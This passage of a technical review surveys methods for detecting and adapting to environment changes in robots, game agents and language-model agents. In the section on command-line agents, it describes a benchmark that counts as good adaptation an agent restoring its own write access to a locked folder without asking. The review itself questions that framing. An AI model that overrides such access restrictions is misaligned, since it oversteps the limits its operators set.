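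Both methods need a clear alarm attached to a particular step. RAPid-Learn handles only changes that make an action fail, and Li and colleagues assume the robot can detect when it is stuck. Our robot could use either method to practise lifting the new pallets. Neither would start on the wet floor, because the robot still reaches the shelf.

### Discarding stale experience

An agent with a learned world model usually keeps training on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. After the environment changes, most of these transitions still come from the old environment, and training on them slows adaptation.

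*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) describes an agent, based on DreamerV3, that discards older transitions when it detects a change. The agent runs a CUSUM on its own prediction error. This error falls slowly as the agent learns, so the detector compares each reading with the previous hundred and reacts only to sudden rises. An alarm cuts the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000 but leaves the neural networks unchanged.

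Yang tested this on a simulated walking figure, with three runs for each change. In the 30,000 frames after gravity doubled, the agent that discarded old data had an average return (total reward per episode) of 323. The average was 268 for an agent that kept all its experience, and 171 for one that restarted the part of its model that predicts the dynamics, much as MBCD starts a new model for new conditions. Over the next 60,000 frames, the averages were 459, 256 and 441 respectively. Halving the strength of the motors gave a similar pattern. Discarding old data therefore led to a faster recovery than restarting the model, but not to a clearly better final result.

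In these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the known time of the change. The detector triggered it only in a separate gravity test, where the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change and the agent recovered just as well. The detector raised no false alarms before the change, but this is weak evidence that it would rarely do so on a robot that works for months. It takes one reading every 100 frames, so if these runs had the same 40,000 frames before the change as the main ones, it took only 400 readings in that period of each run.

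Forgetting also has a price. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept everything recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded its old data reached about 716. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this as a tradeoff between data that are wrong and data that are too few. For an agent that estimates a single average, forgetting helps when

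(ρ² − ρ_*w*²) *M*² > σ² (1/*w* − 1/*N*)

Here *M* is the size of the change and σ² is the variance of the noise. The agent can use all *N* stored observations, of which a share ρ is stale, or only the latest *w*, of which a share ρ_*w* is stale. Suppose our robot has records of 1,000 one-metre drives, the last 100 on the wet floor, and its usual spread, σ, is 3 centimetres. Using only the last 100 gives a better estimate of the shortfall if the true shortfall exceeds about 0.3 centimetres.

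Training a neural network to predict many variables in many situations takes far more data than estimating an average, so discarding old data does more harm. In the walking task, discarding it hurt when the motors lost 40% of their strength but helped when they lost 50%. The next table shows average returns over the 90,000 frames after a change, for three ways of managing the buffer. The agent with only recent data kept the latest 10,000 transitions throughout, and the one with a diverse mix kept a broader sample of past transitions.

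| Change | Everything | Only recent data | Diverse mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

If the old conditions return, the old data become useful again. A detector that has just seen the motors weaken can't determine whether they will recover, so even a perfect alarm isn't enough to decide what to do. Yang and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses between keeping all the data and keeping only recent data, based on how strongly the joints respond to commands. Given complete recordings, the rule located the permanent loss of half the motors' strength one episode after it happened in all five runs, but chose the better response in only three.

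### Does recovery depend on detection?

It seems obvious that an agent has to detect a change before it can recover from it. The argument has three premises:

- The change makes the agent's current behaviour worse at the task.
- Performance stays low unless the agent changes its model or its way of choosing actions.
- The agent makes a suitable change only if it has detected that something is different.

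Each premise can fail. Some agents perform as well after a change as before it. When Mohan and colleagues roughly doubled gravity in CartPole++, HYDRA's performance didn't drop, so it had nothing to recover from. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a second learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, kept a return near 800 after a motor failed, and forgetting old data barely raised that return.

Performance can also recover while the model stays wrong, as when PLANEX retries a lift until it works. An agent that never stops learning can adapt without an alarm, as the walking figure did when gravity rose by half. The diverse mix also works without an alarm, since the agent keeps it whether or not anything has changed.

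Holder and colleagues reported a similar result from the SAIL-ON evaluations, where how well an agent performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents were "robust", meaning that they didn't adapt but were resilient because their approach didn't rely on the details that had changed. They conclude that designers should combine resilience with adaptation, and that agents have to balance the resources they use for each task.

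The programme's measures of adaptation give a robust agent full credit even if it never raises an alarm. One divides the agent's performance after the change by a standard agent's performance before it. If both agents win 90% of their games before the change and the robust agent still wins 90% afterwards, it scores 1, the same as an agent that detected the change, lost a few games and then learned to win more. Another measure divides the agent's performance after the change by the sum of both agents' performance after it, so an agent that wins 60% of its games when the standard agent wins 40% scores 0.6.

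This is good evidence that detection isn't always necessary, but Holder and colleagues state it as a general lesson, without figures for particular agents or changes. Detection and performance could also be weakly linked across all the tests but strongly linked in the cases where the old behaviour stopped working. For example, if half the changes are harmless, missing them lowers an agent's detection score without affecting its performance.

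Their finding that characterizing a change helped agents little should also be interpreted carefully, because in the programme's last phase agents had to describe changes using the programme's eight types. Knowing that a change belongs to the "environment" type wouldn't tell our robot how to drive on a wet floor. But HYDRA also characterizes a change when it corrects the cart's mass in its model, and that correction is itself the adaptation.

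The replay experiments show where an alarm is still valuable. Keeping only recent data all the time lowered the walking figure's return by about 200 when nothing had changed. In a separate set of runs, Yang and colleagues cleared the buffer once, at the moment the motors lost half their strength. The average return was 425, compared with 288 for keeping only recent data throughout and 220 for keeping everything. An agent can get that benefit only if it knows when the change happened. The same applies to any response whose drawbacks are too great for constant use.

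### When silence is dangerous

Performance measures can also miss a danger until it causes harm. The robot that steers by laser reaches the shelf despite the wet floor, so it is robust by the standards of its task. But if the water cuts the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor from 0.6 to 0.2, braking from two metres a second takes about a metre instead of 34 centimetres. The deliveries still arrive, and their number and timing may not reveal the danger before a person steps out in front of the robot.

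Stopping to ask is the natural response here, and it requires much less information from the alarm than repair does. The robot can stop without determining whether the floor or its wheels are at fault, as long as harm is likely enough to justify the interruption. If a call to a worker takes ten minutes and a collision would do damage equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a collision exceeds about one in 6,000. The alarm also has to come before the accident, so detection delay matters more than it does for an agent that can fail a few times without serious harm.

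Learning by trial is a poor substitute in such a situation, because the agent has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know. Li and colleagues note that restricting what the agent may try would be useful where unsafe actions are possible, but they leave this outside the scope of their work. A robot that hasn't detected a change can't respond to it by stopping or by restricting itself to safe actions.

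### Language-model agents in changed terminals

Agents built on large language models rarely have an explicit domain model to repair. They rely on assumptions that may never be written down, such as that a folder is writable or that a command accepts a certain option. Singh and colleagues built their tests by finding these assumptions and breaking them one at a time.

A language model, GPT-5.5, solves an ordinary command-line task several times. It then looks through the successful runs for assumptions that the instructions don't mention, and changes the environment so that one of these assumptions no longer holds. The changed task goes into the test only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised one works, and GPT-5.5 can still solve the task in at least one attempt. This selection may favour GPT-5.5 when it later takes the test.

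All seven models did worse on the altered tasks, and those that did well on the ordinary tasks didn't always adapt well. On the set of 140 task pairs, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 fell from 92.7% to 74.7%. On two other sets, the average success rate dropped from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

Singh and colleagues then added an exact description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to deal with it. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Knowing about the change helped here, in contrast to the SAIL-ON finding, and two differences between the tests could explain why. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeat the original solution, so an agent could seldom succeed by carrying on as before. Their description was also specific enough to act on, unlike a label that gives only the type of change.

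In GPT-5.5's analysis of the runs without this description, Grok-4.20 recognized the change in 80%, about as often as GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79% of runs and revised its approach in 78%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55% and 47%. The weaker agents more often repeated a command that had already failed. An alarm alone would therefore have helped them little.

Singh and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to have better habits. They had it label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, so that it had to identify the action's purpose.

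| Training | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary tasks and altered versions of them | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with each action labelled | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Practice on altered tasks helped most, and the labels added about eight points. Two schemes that rewarded the model for particular patterns of labels raised success on altered tasks by less than one point, and a third, meant to encourage exploration followed by diagnosis, lowered it to 25.1%. On a different set of tasks, training on altered versions without the labels raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%, so it's unclear how far these habits carry over to unfamiliar work.

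Other tests from 2026 change an agent's surroundings. Singh and colleagues mention *PlanBench-XL* and *CostBench*, which vary the available tools, *RepoMirage*, which alters the contents of the workspace, and *Agent Meltdowns*, which disturbs the conditions the agent runs in. They note that these tests mostly choose the kinds of change in advance, whereas theirs derives each change from what a successful run relied on.

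In Singh and colleagues' own test, an agent succeeds only if it completes the original task without human help. One of their examples of good adaptation is an agent that finds a folder read-only, restores its own write access and carries on. In a real company, somebody may have locked that folder on purpose, so asking first might well be the right thing to do, but an agent that stopped to ask would fail the test. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task can involve harmful actions or break operating rules, and they recommend that evaluations also assess how an agent behaves along the way.

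## How the methods compare when the world changes

The table below shows how each family of methods responds to the four changes in the warehouse. Anomaly detection has two rows because detectors that score observations and detectors that score transitions respond to different changes.

| Method | Wet floor | New pallet | Closed aisle, out of sight | Green wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan recognition | Only if other robots slow down or avoid it | Only if other robots leave it behind | Yes, after several detours | No alarm |
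| Anomaly detection on observations | No, because every position is familiar | Yes, possibly from one image | Only with a model of traffic | Unnecessary alarm if it uses the camera |
| Anomaly detection on transitions | Yes, after some metres of slipping | When a lift fails | Only with a model of traffic | Unnecessary alarm if it predicts images |
| Plan monitoring | Only with a detailed model of the drive or a check on its duration | Yes, when the forks come up empty | Only if the robot's own route uses the aisle | No alarm, unless the model includes colour |
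| Fault diagnosis | Yes, but it points to the scanner unless grip is on the list | When a lift fails, but it points to the wrong part unless the fit is on the list | Only with a model of the other robots' routes | No alarm |

We worked out these entries by reasoning through the example, not by running experiments. Most of them depend more on the information a method has than on the method itself. Fault diagnosis can detect the closed aisle only because we gave it assumptions about other robots' maps, destinations and habits. An anomaly detector with a good model of traffic would flag the same detours, but it wouldn't explain them.

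No published study appears to have tested all four families of methods on the same changes. A few studies have directly compared two or three methods on the same changes. The rest of the evidence comes from separate tests with different changes, trial lengths and ways of counting.

### HYDRA's monitors in Science Birds

HYDRA checks for both unknown objects and unexpected rewards, so the two methods can be compared directly. In their 2023 preprint, Mohan and colleagues report how well the reward monitor separated changed from unchanged play in Science Birds. Its AUC was 0.909 when gravity stopped acting on the birds and about 0.86 when objects interacted differently, for example when red birds could fly through platforms. It was about 0.53, hardly better than guessing, for new objects and for a storm that affected the birds' flight.

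The object monitor did well where the reward monitor failed, flagging all the new objects except the orange bird, which its classifier mislabeled as a red one. But it compares objects with a list of known types, so it cannot detect when familiar objects obey different laws of motion.

Each monitor detects some of the changes the other misses, but not all of them. Neither is useful for detecting the storm, which adds no new object and barely affects the reward monitor's scores. Both may also fail on the orange bird, since the object monitor missed it and the reward monitor was generally poor at detecting new objects.

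HYDRA's third monitor, plan inconsistency, might close the first gap. It compares the bird's maximum height with the simulated height, so it could respond to a storm strong enough to change the flight path. Mohan and colleagues don't report a separate detection rate for it, but they plot its score in a test that had stronger gravity and no storms. The score rose as soon as gravity changed and fell again as HYDRA repaired its model.

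The AUC figures also don't show how long an alarm would take. HYDRA's rule for Science Birds requires the reward score to stay above its threshold for at least four episodes in a row. Suppose each episode gives one score, the scores are normally distributed with the same spread before and after the change, and 30% of unchanged episodes score above the threshold. The table shows how long it would then take, on average, to get four scores in a row above the threshold at each AUC.

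| Change | AUC (2023) | Implied wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity stops acting on birds | 0.909 | 5 episodes |
| Changed interactions | about 0.86 | 6 episodes |
| New objects, or a storm | about 0.53 | 114 episodes |
| No change | 0.5 | 175 episodes |

Mohan and colleagues' trials in this game lasted 30 episodes. The reward monitor would take an average of 114 episodes to raise an alarm over a storm, so most trials would end before it did. Any alarm that did come would be weak evidence that something had changed.

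### Boats on the Potomac

In the most direct test of plan recognition against another method, Auslander, Gupta and Aha (*Maritime Threat Detection using Plan Recognition*, 2012) compared two plan recognisers with a behaviour recogniser on simulated boat traffic on the Potomac River, near Washington. They ran each of four scenarios ten times with random variations.

One plan recogniser uses a planner to generate the route a boat would take for each of its possible goals, with the expected speed and activity on every stretch. It discards a route when the boat's speed, course or position no longer fits. If the boat deviates, the recogniser first replans, because the boat may only be avoiding a collision. It reports an anomaly if no plan fits. The other plan recogniser works similarly but retrieves routes from a handmade collection of cases, with a separate collection for manoeuvres that avoid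 collisions.

The behaviour recogniser uses weighted logical rules, not routes, to label what a boat is currently doing, such as cruising or docking. One rule is that a moving boat is not docked. For the collision scenarios, Auslander and colleagues added rules about head-on approaches and about whether a boat is on its intended path.

In two of the scenarios, a boat behaved abnormally. In one, a ferry went to the wrong dock instead of returning home, and in the other, a motorboat kept heading straight at another boat when the rules required it to turn. The table shows how much of the abnormal activity each recogniser labelled correctly and how long it took to produce its first correct label.

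| Abnormal event (2012) | Planner-based recogniser | Case-based recogniser | Behaviour recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry goes to the wrong dock | 93%, after 118 seconds | 98%, after 27 seconds | Never detected |
| Motorboat fails to give way | 88%, after 90 seconds | 91%, after 65 seconds | 97%, after 11 seconds |

The behaviour recogniser missed the diverted ferry because its rules didn't specify where the ferry should go, and the boat always cruised or docked normally. It also did worse on normal traffic. On the ferry's usual run, it labelled 78% of all activity correctly, compared with 86% for the planner-based recogniser and 84% for the case-based one. When two motorboats avoided each other correctly, it recognised 77% of the avoidance, while the case-based recogniser recognised all of it.

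The plan recognisers did worse than the behaviour recogniser on the motorboat that failed to give way. According to the results section, the differences in accuracy were not significant, although the abstract describes the plan recognisers as significantly outperformed on anomalous cases. The plan recognisers' longer delay is more of a concern. Two boats heading towards each other at 20 knots each get about 1.3 kilometres closer in 65 seconds, but only about 220 metres closer in 11. Auslander and colleagues suggest that the behaviour recogniser's rules generalise better in such situations. The plan recognisers also wait a set time for the boat to start an avoidance manoeuvre, which would account for some of the delay.

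This result should partly carry over to the warehouse. A robot on a detour is like the diverted ferry. Each movement is normal and only the route is unusual, so a recogniser needs information about the usual routes. A robot skidding towards a person is like the motorboat, and an alarm based on its current motion would probably be faster.

But the test favoured the plan recognisers. The simulated boats followed the same planning model that the planner-based recogniser used. The case-based recogniser's library had four cases for routes and two for avoidance, all written by hand for these scenarios. A real harbour has many more routes, any of which could be missing from the library. Auslander and colleagues measured how accurately each recogniser labelled activities, but didn't report a separate false alarm rate. The diverted ferry shows the value of route information more than the value of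 plan recognition, because an anomaly detector trained on past ferry trips would have that information too.

Each abnormal event was something one boat did once. The river and its rules stayed the same, so neither event was an environment change in the sense used here.

### Hidden changes in Monopoly

The SAIL-ON evaluators tested several teams' agents in Monopoly without revealing the changes in advance. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report results for their own agent and the best competing team's in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple opponents, and one change took effect at some point and lasted for the rest of the trial. The detection figure is the share of correctly detected trials (CDT).

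The evaluators sorted the changes into new classes (such as new kinds of property and new actions), changed attributes (such as rents and mortgage rates), and changed representations (such as the order of properties on the board).

| Change (2021) | Detected | Detected, best competitor | Games won | Games won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| New classes, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
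| New classes, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| New classes, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attributes, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed positions and colour sets, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Changed positions and colour sets, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Changed positions and colour sets, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

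The agent's design helps explain its success with attributes. It keeps a list of expected values, such as the rent of each property, and compares them with what it observes. The game reports some values directly, but the agent learns others only by acting, for example by selling a property. For dice, the agent estimates how often each number comes up and updates the estimate as it plays. This approach is close to checking the effects of a plan, and it works best for quantities already on the list.

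The exact percentages are uncertain. If 32% means 8 trials out of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 52%. The gap between attributes and the other categories is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the differences between easy, medium and hard often aren't.

The agent's detection rate was a poor predictor of its win rate. The agent detected 32% of the hardest changes to positions and won 82% of those games, more than in the unchanged game. It detected 48% of the hardest new classes but won only 29% of the games with them. Across the nine categories, the correlation between detection rate and win rate is about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. This agrees with the SAIL-ON finding that performance after a change didn't depend directly on accurate detection.

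One reason is that changes that look similar can differ greatly in importance. Kejriwal and Thomas use the example of Boardwalk and Park Place, two expensive properties of the same colour in Monopoly. A player has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build at once, and a good player would exploit this. If both turn lime green, play is the same as before. An agent that checks colours against a list would flag both changes equally easily, and an evaluator who scores detection would give it equal credit for each.

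Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, tested a separate Monopoly system that stores the board and the rules as a knowledge graph, a network of linked entities such as a property and its price. The system treats a new or missing link as a change, and it also monitors how often each dice or card value occurs. In altered games that an independent team created and kept secret, it detected 73.8% of the changes and raised no false alarms.

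When Peng and colleagues' system detected a change, it did so in a single step. Their reported average of 5.86 steps is misleading because it includes the length of the games in which the system missed the change, which must have averaged about 20 steps. The SAIL-ON measure, which covers only correctly detected trials, would give a delay of one step. The win rate didn't always fall when the system missed a change, so some of the missed changes may have been harmless.

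### A logic-based agent that had to act to find out

The best Monopoly results came later, in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Its agent predicts the next state from explicit rules and compares the prediction with what happens. It flags actions it doesn't know, actions that fail even though their preconditions hold, and actions that succeed even though a precondition doesn't hold. The last check can reveal a helpful change if some player tries the supposedly impossible action.

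The agent then looks for the rule that has changed. Suppose a player with $500 pays a fine to get out of jail, and the agent's rules set that fine at $50. The agent expects the player to have $450 left but observes $477. It replaces the fixed fine in its rules with every possible value from $1 to $500 and removes the values that don't fit the observation, which leaves $23. This combines a check on effects with a simple form of fault diagnosis. As with grip on the wet floor, it works only if the model already includes a rule for the fine.

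A third party tested the agent on more than 60 hidden changes, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. The changes included new actions, such as choosing to stay in jail, new interactions, such as loans between players, and new relations between properties. The rate of correctly detected trials (CDT) was 100% in eight of the nine combinations of change type and difficulty, and 80% for hard changes in relations. The agent raised no false alarms.

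These results are impressive but depend on a world with exact symbols. The game reports a player's cash to the dollar, so a difference of $27 certainly means something has changed, but a robot's sensors don't provide that certainty. The figures also come from a Python version of much of the detector, which Thai and colleagues used because the original logic program could take too long to run.

The agent missed some changes because they became visible only when a player owned a particular set of properties, and it sometimes went through the whole test without getting that set. For instance, a new rule about building on the green properties has no visible effect until somebody owns all of them, which is expensive. Our robot would likewise miss a change in any aisle that neither it nor the other robots use.

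Missing those changes didn't hurt the agent. It missed a fifth of the hard changes in relations, but the reported scores translate into a win rate of about 94% for them, compared with about 79% for the medium ones, where it missed none.

The two sets of changes differ, so this doesn't make detection useless. Thai and colleagues also ran a better test, comparing the same agent with and without its component for detecting and handling changes. With the component, the average win rate rose from 76% to 83% for new actions, from 68% to 82% for relations and from 73% to 90% for interactions. This was an internal test, and it measures detection and adaptation together.

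### Running every monitor at once

No single method detects every change, but running them all and raising an alarm whenever any of them does produces more false alarms. If three independent monitors each have a 2% chance of a false alarm per episode, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Over 50 episodes, the chance of no false alarm is 0.98¹⁵⁰, which is under 5%, compared with 36% for one monitor.

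Assuming that the three monitors' false alarms are independent gives a combined rate close to the maximum of 6%, which is the sum of their individual rates. If all the false alarms came in the same episodes, the combined rate would be only 2%. Monitors that share a sensor will often raise false alarms together, so the real rate would usually be between 2% and 6%.

The usual remedy is to make each monitor stricter. Three independent monitors can keep the combined rate at 2% if each has a false alarm rate of about 0.67%. Suppose a change raises one monitor's score by two standard deviations and doesn't affect the others. If scores are normally distributed, that monitor alone, with a 2% false alarm rate, would catch the change in 48% of episodes. The three stricter monitors together would catch it in about 33%, so the average wait would rise from about two episodes to three. The extra delay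 is a small drawback, given that the three monitors also cover changes that the single monitor wouldn't respond to at all.

Monitors that accumulate evidence lose even less. With CUSUM, adding the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, to the threshold roughly offsets the extra false alarms from running three monitors. On the wet floor, this delays the alarm from about 18 metres to about 21.

Requiring two monitors to agree would cut false alarms much further. Three independent monitors with false-alarm rates of 2% would produce a false agreement in only about 0.12% of episodes, and 94% of trials would get through 50 episodes without one. But if a change affects only one monitor, the rule detects it only if another monitor raises a false alarm in the same episode. In the example above, the detection rate would drop from 48% to about 2%. Many entries in the warehouse table show a method responding to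 a change that most of the others miss, so this rule would miss the changes for which the robot needs several methods.

Stricter thresholds don't prevent alarms about nuisance changes, because those alarms aren't random. If the robot's camera detector reliably responds to the green wall, the combination of monitors will too, so somebody has to decide which monitors can stop the robot by themselves.

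The calculation also assumes an accurately measured false alarm rate for each monitor. To measure that rate in an unfamiliar building, a robot would have to collect normal scores over a period known to be free of changes.

### Why the published rates can't be ranked

Ranking the methods by their Monopoly figures would mean very little, even though all three were tested on the same game. The figures are 73.8% for Peng and colleagues (2021), between 32% and 90% for Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), and between 80% and 100% for Thai and colleagues (2023).

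Which agent scores higher depends on the mix of changes in the test. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent detected about 56% of changes if we weight their nine categories equally, with an average of 85% for changes to attributes alone and 42% for everything else. Peng and colleagues knew only that any rule or attribute of the board might change, and their agent scored 73.8%. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent could have beaten that score on a test made up mostly of attribute changes, but would probably have fallen below it on a test with few of them.

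The 2023 test used entirely different categories: actions, interactions and relations. The rise from 2021 to 2023 could therefore reflect better methods, changes that were easier to detect, or both. Kejriwal and Thomas add that the evaluators periodically released some of the hidden changes they had already used, to help the teams improve. Knowing what kinds of change the evaluators tended to invent may have helped the teams build later agents.

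Recent results in other fields depend on the mix in the same way. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026) reports how often a language-model system recognised a type of oil-well fault as new when it had been hidden from the system.

| Hidden fault (2026) | Recognised as new |
|---|---|
| Safety valve closes by itself | 99 of 99 |
| Flow through the control valve suddenly restricted | 67 of 70 |
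| Mineral scale in the control valve | 166 of 175 |
| Ice-like hydrate in the production line | 56 of 61 |
| Severe slugging (surges of liquid and gas) | 103 of 123 |
| Sudden rise in water and sediment | 51 of 72 |
| Hydrate in the service line | 6 of 11 |

The overall rate was 89.7%, but it would be 84.5% if every fault were equally common. The rate for the last fault is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 79%. The system could also recognise a fault as new without identifying it consistently. It gave the 51 cases of rising water and sediment 51 different names.

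The results are also hard to compare because some studies score single images and others score whole runs. The detection rates of under 3% from NovelCraft (2022) are for single images, while the WOW-agent's perfect score on changed balls (2022) is for whole runs, in which evidence built up. If a detector had an independent 3% chance of catching each novel image, it would catch at least one in a sequence of 100 about 95% of the time. Its false alarms would also accumulate over the sequence, so neither percentage is enough to judge the detector.

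We can't correct for these differences by adjusting for difficulty, because nobody knows how to measure difficulty beforehand. Holder and colleagues report, as one of the lessons of SAIL-ON, that no clear set of variables determines how difficult a task is, and that the difficulty depends heavily on the agent's own abilities. The 2021 Monopoly results support this. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent detected slightly more of the "hard" new classes than of the "easy" ones. For changed attributes, its detection rate fell from 90% at medium difficulty to 75% at hard, while the best competitor's fell from 90% to 20%.
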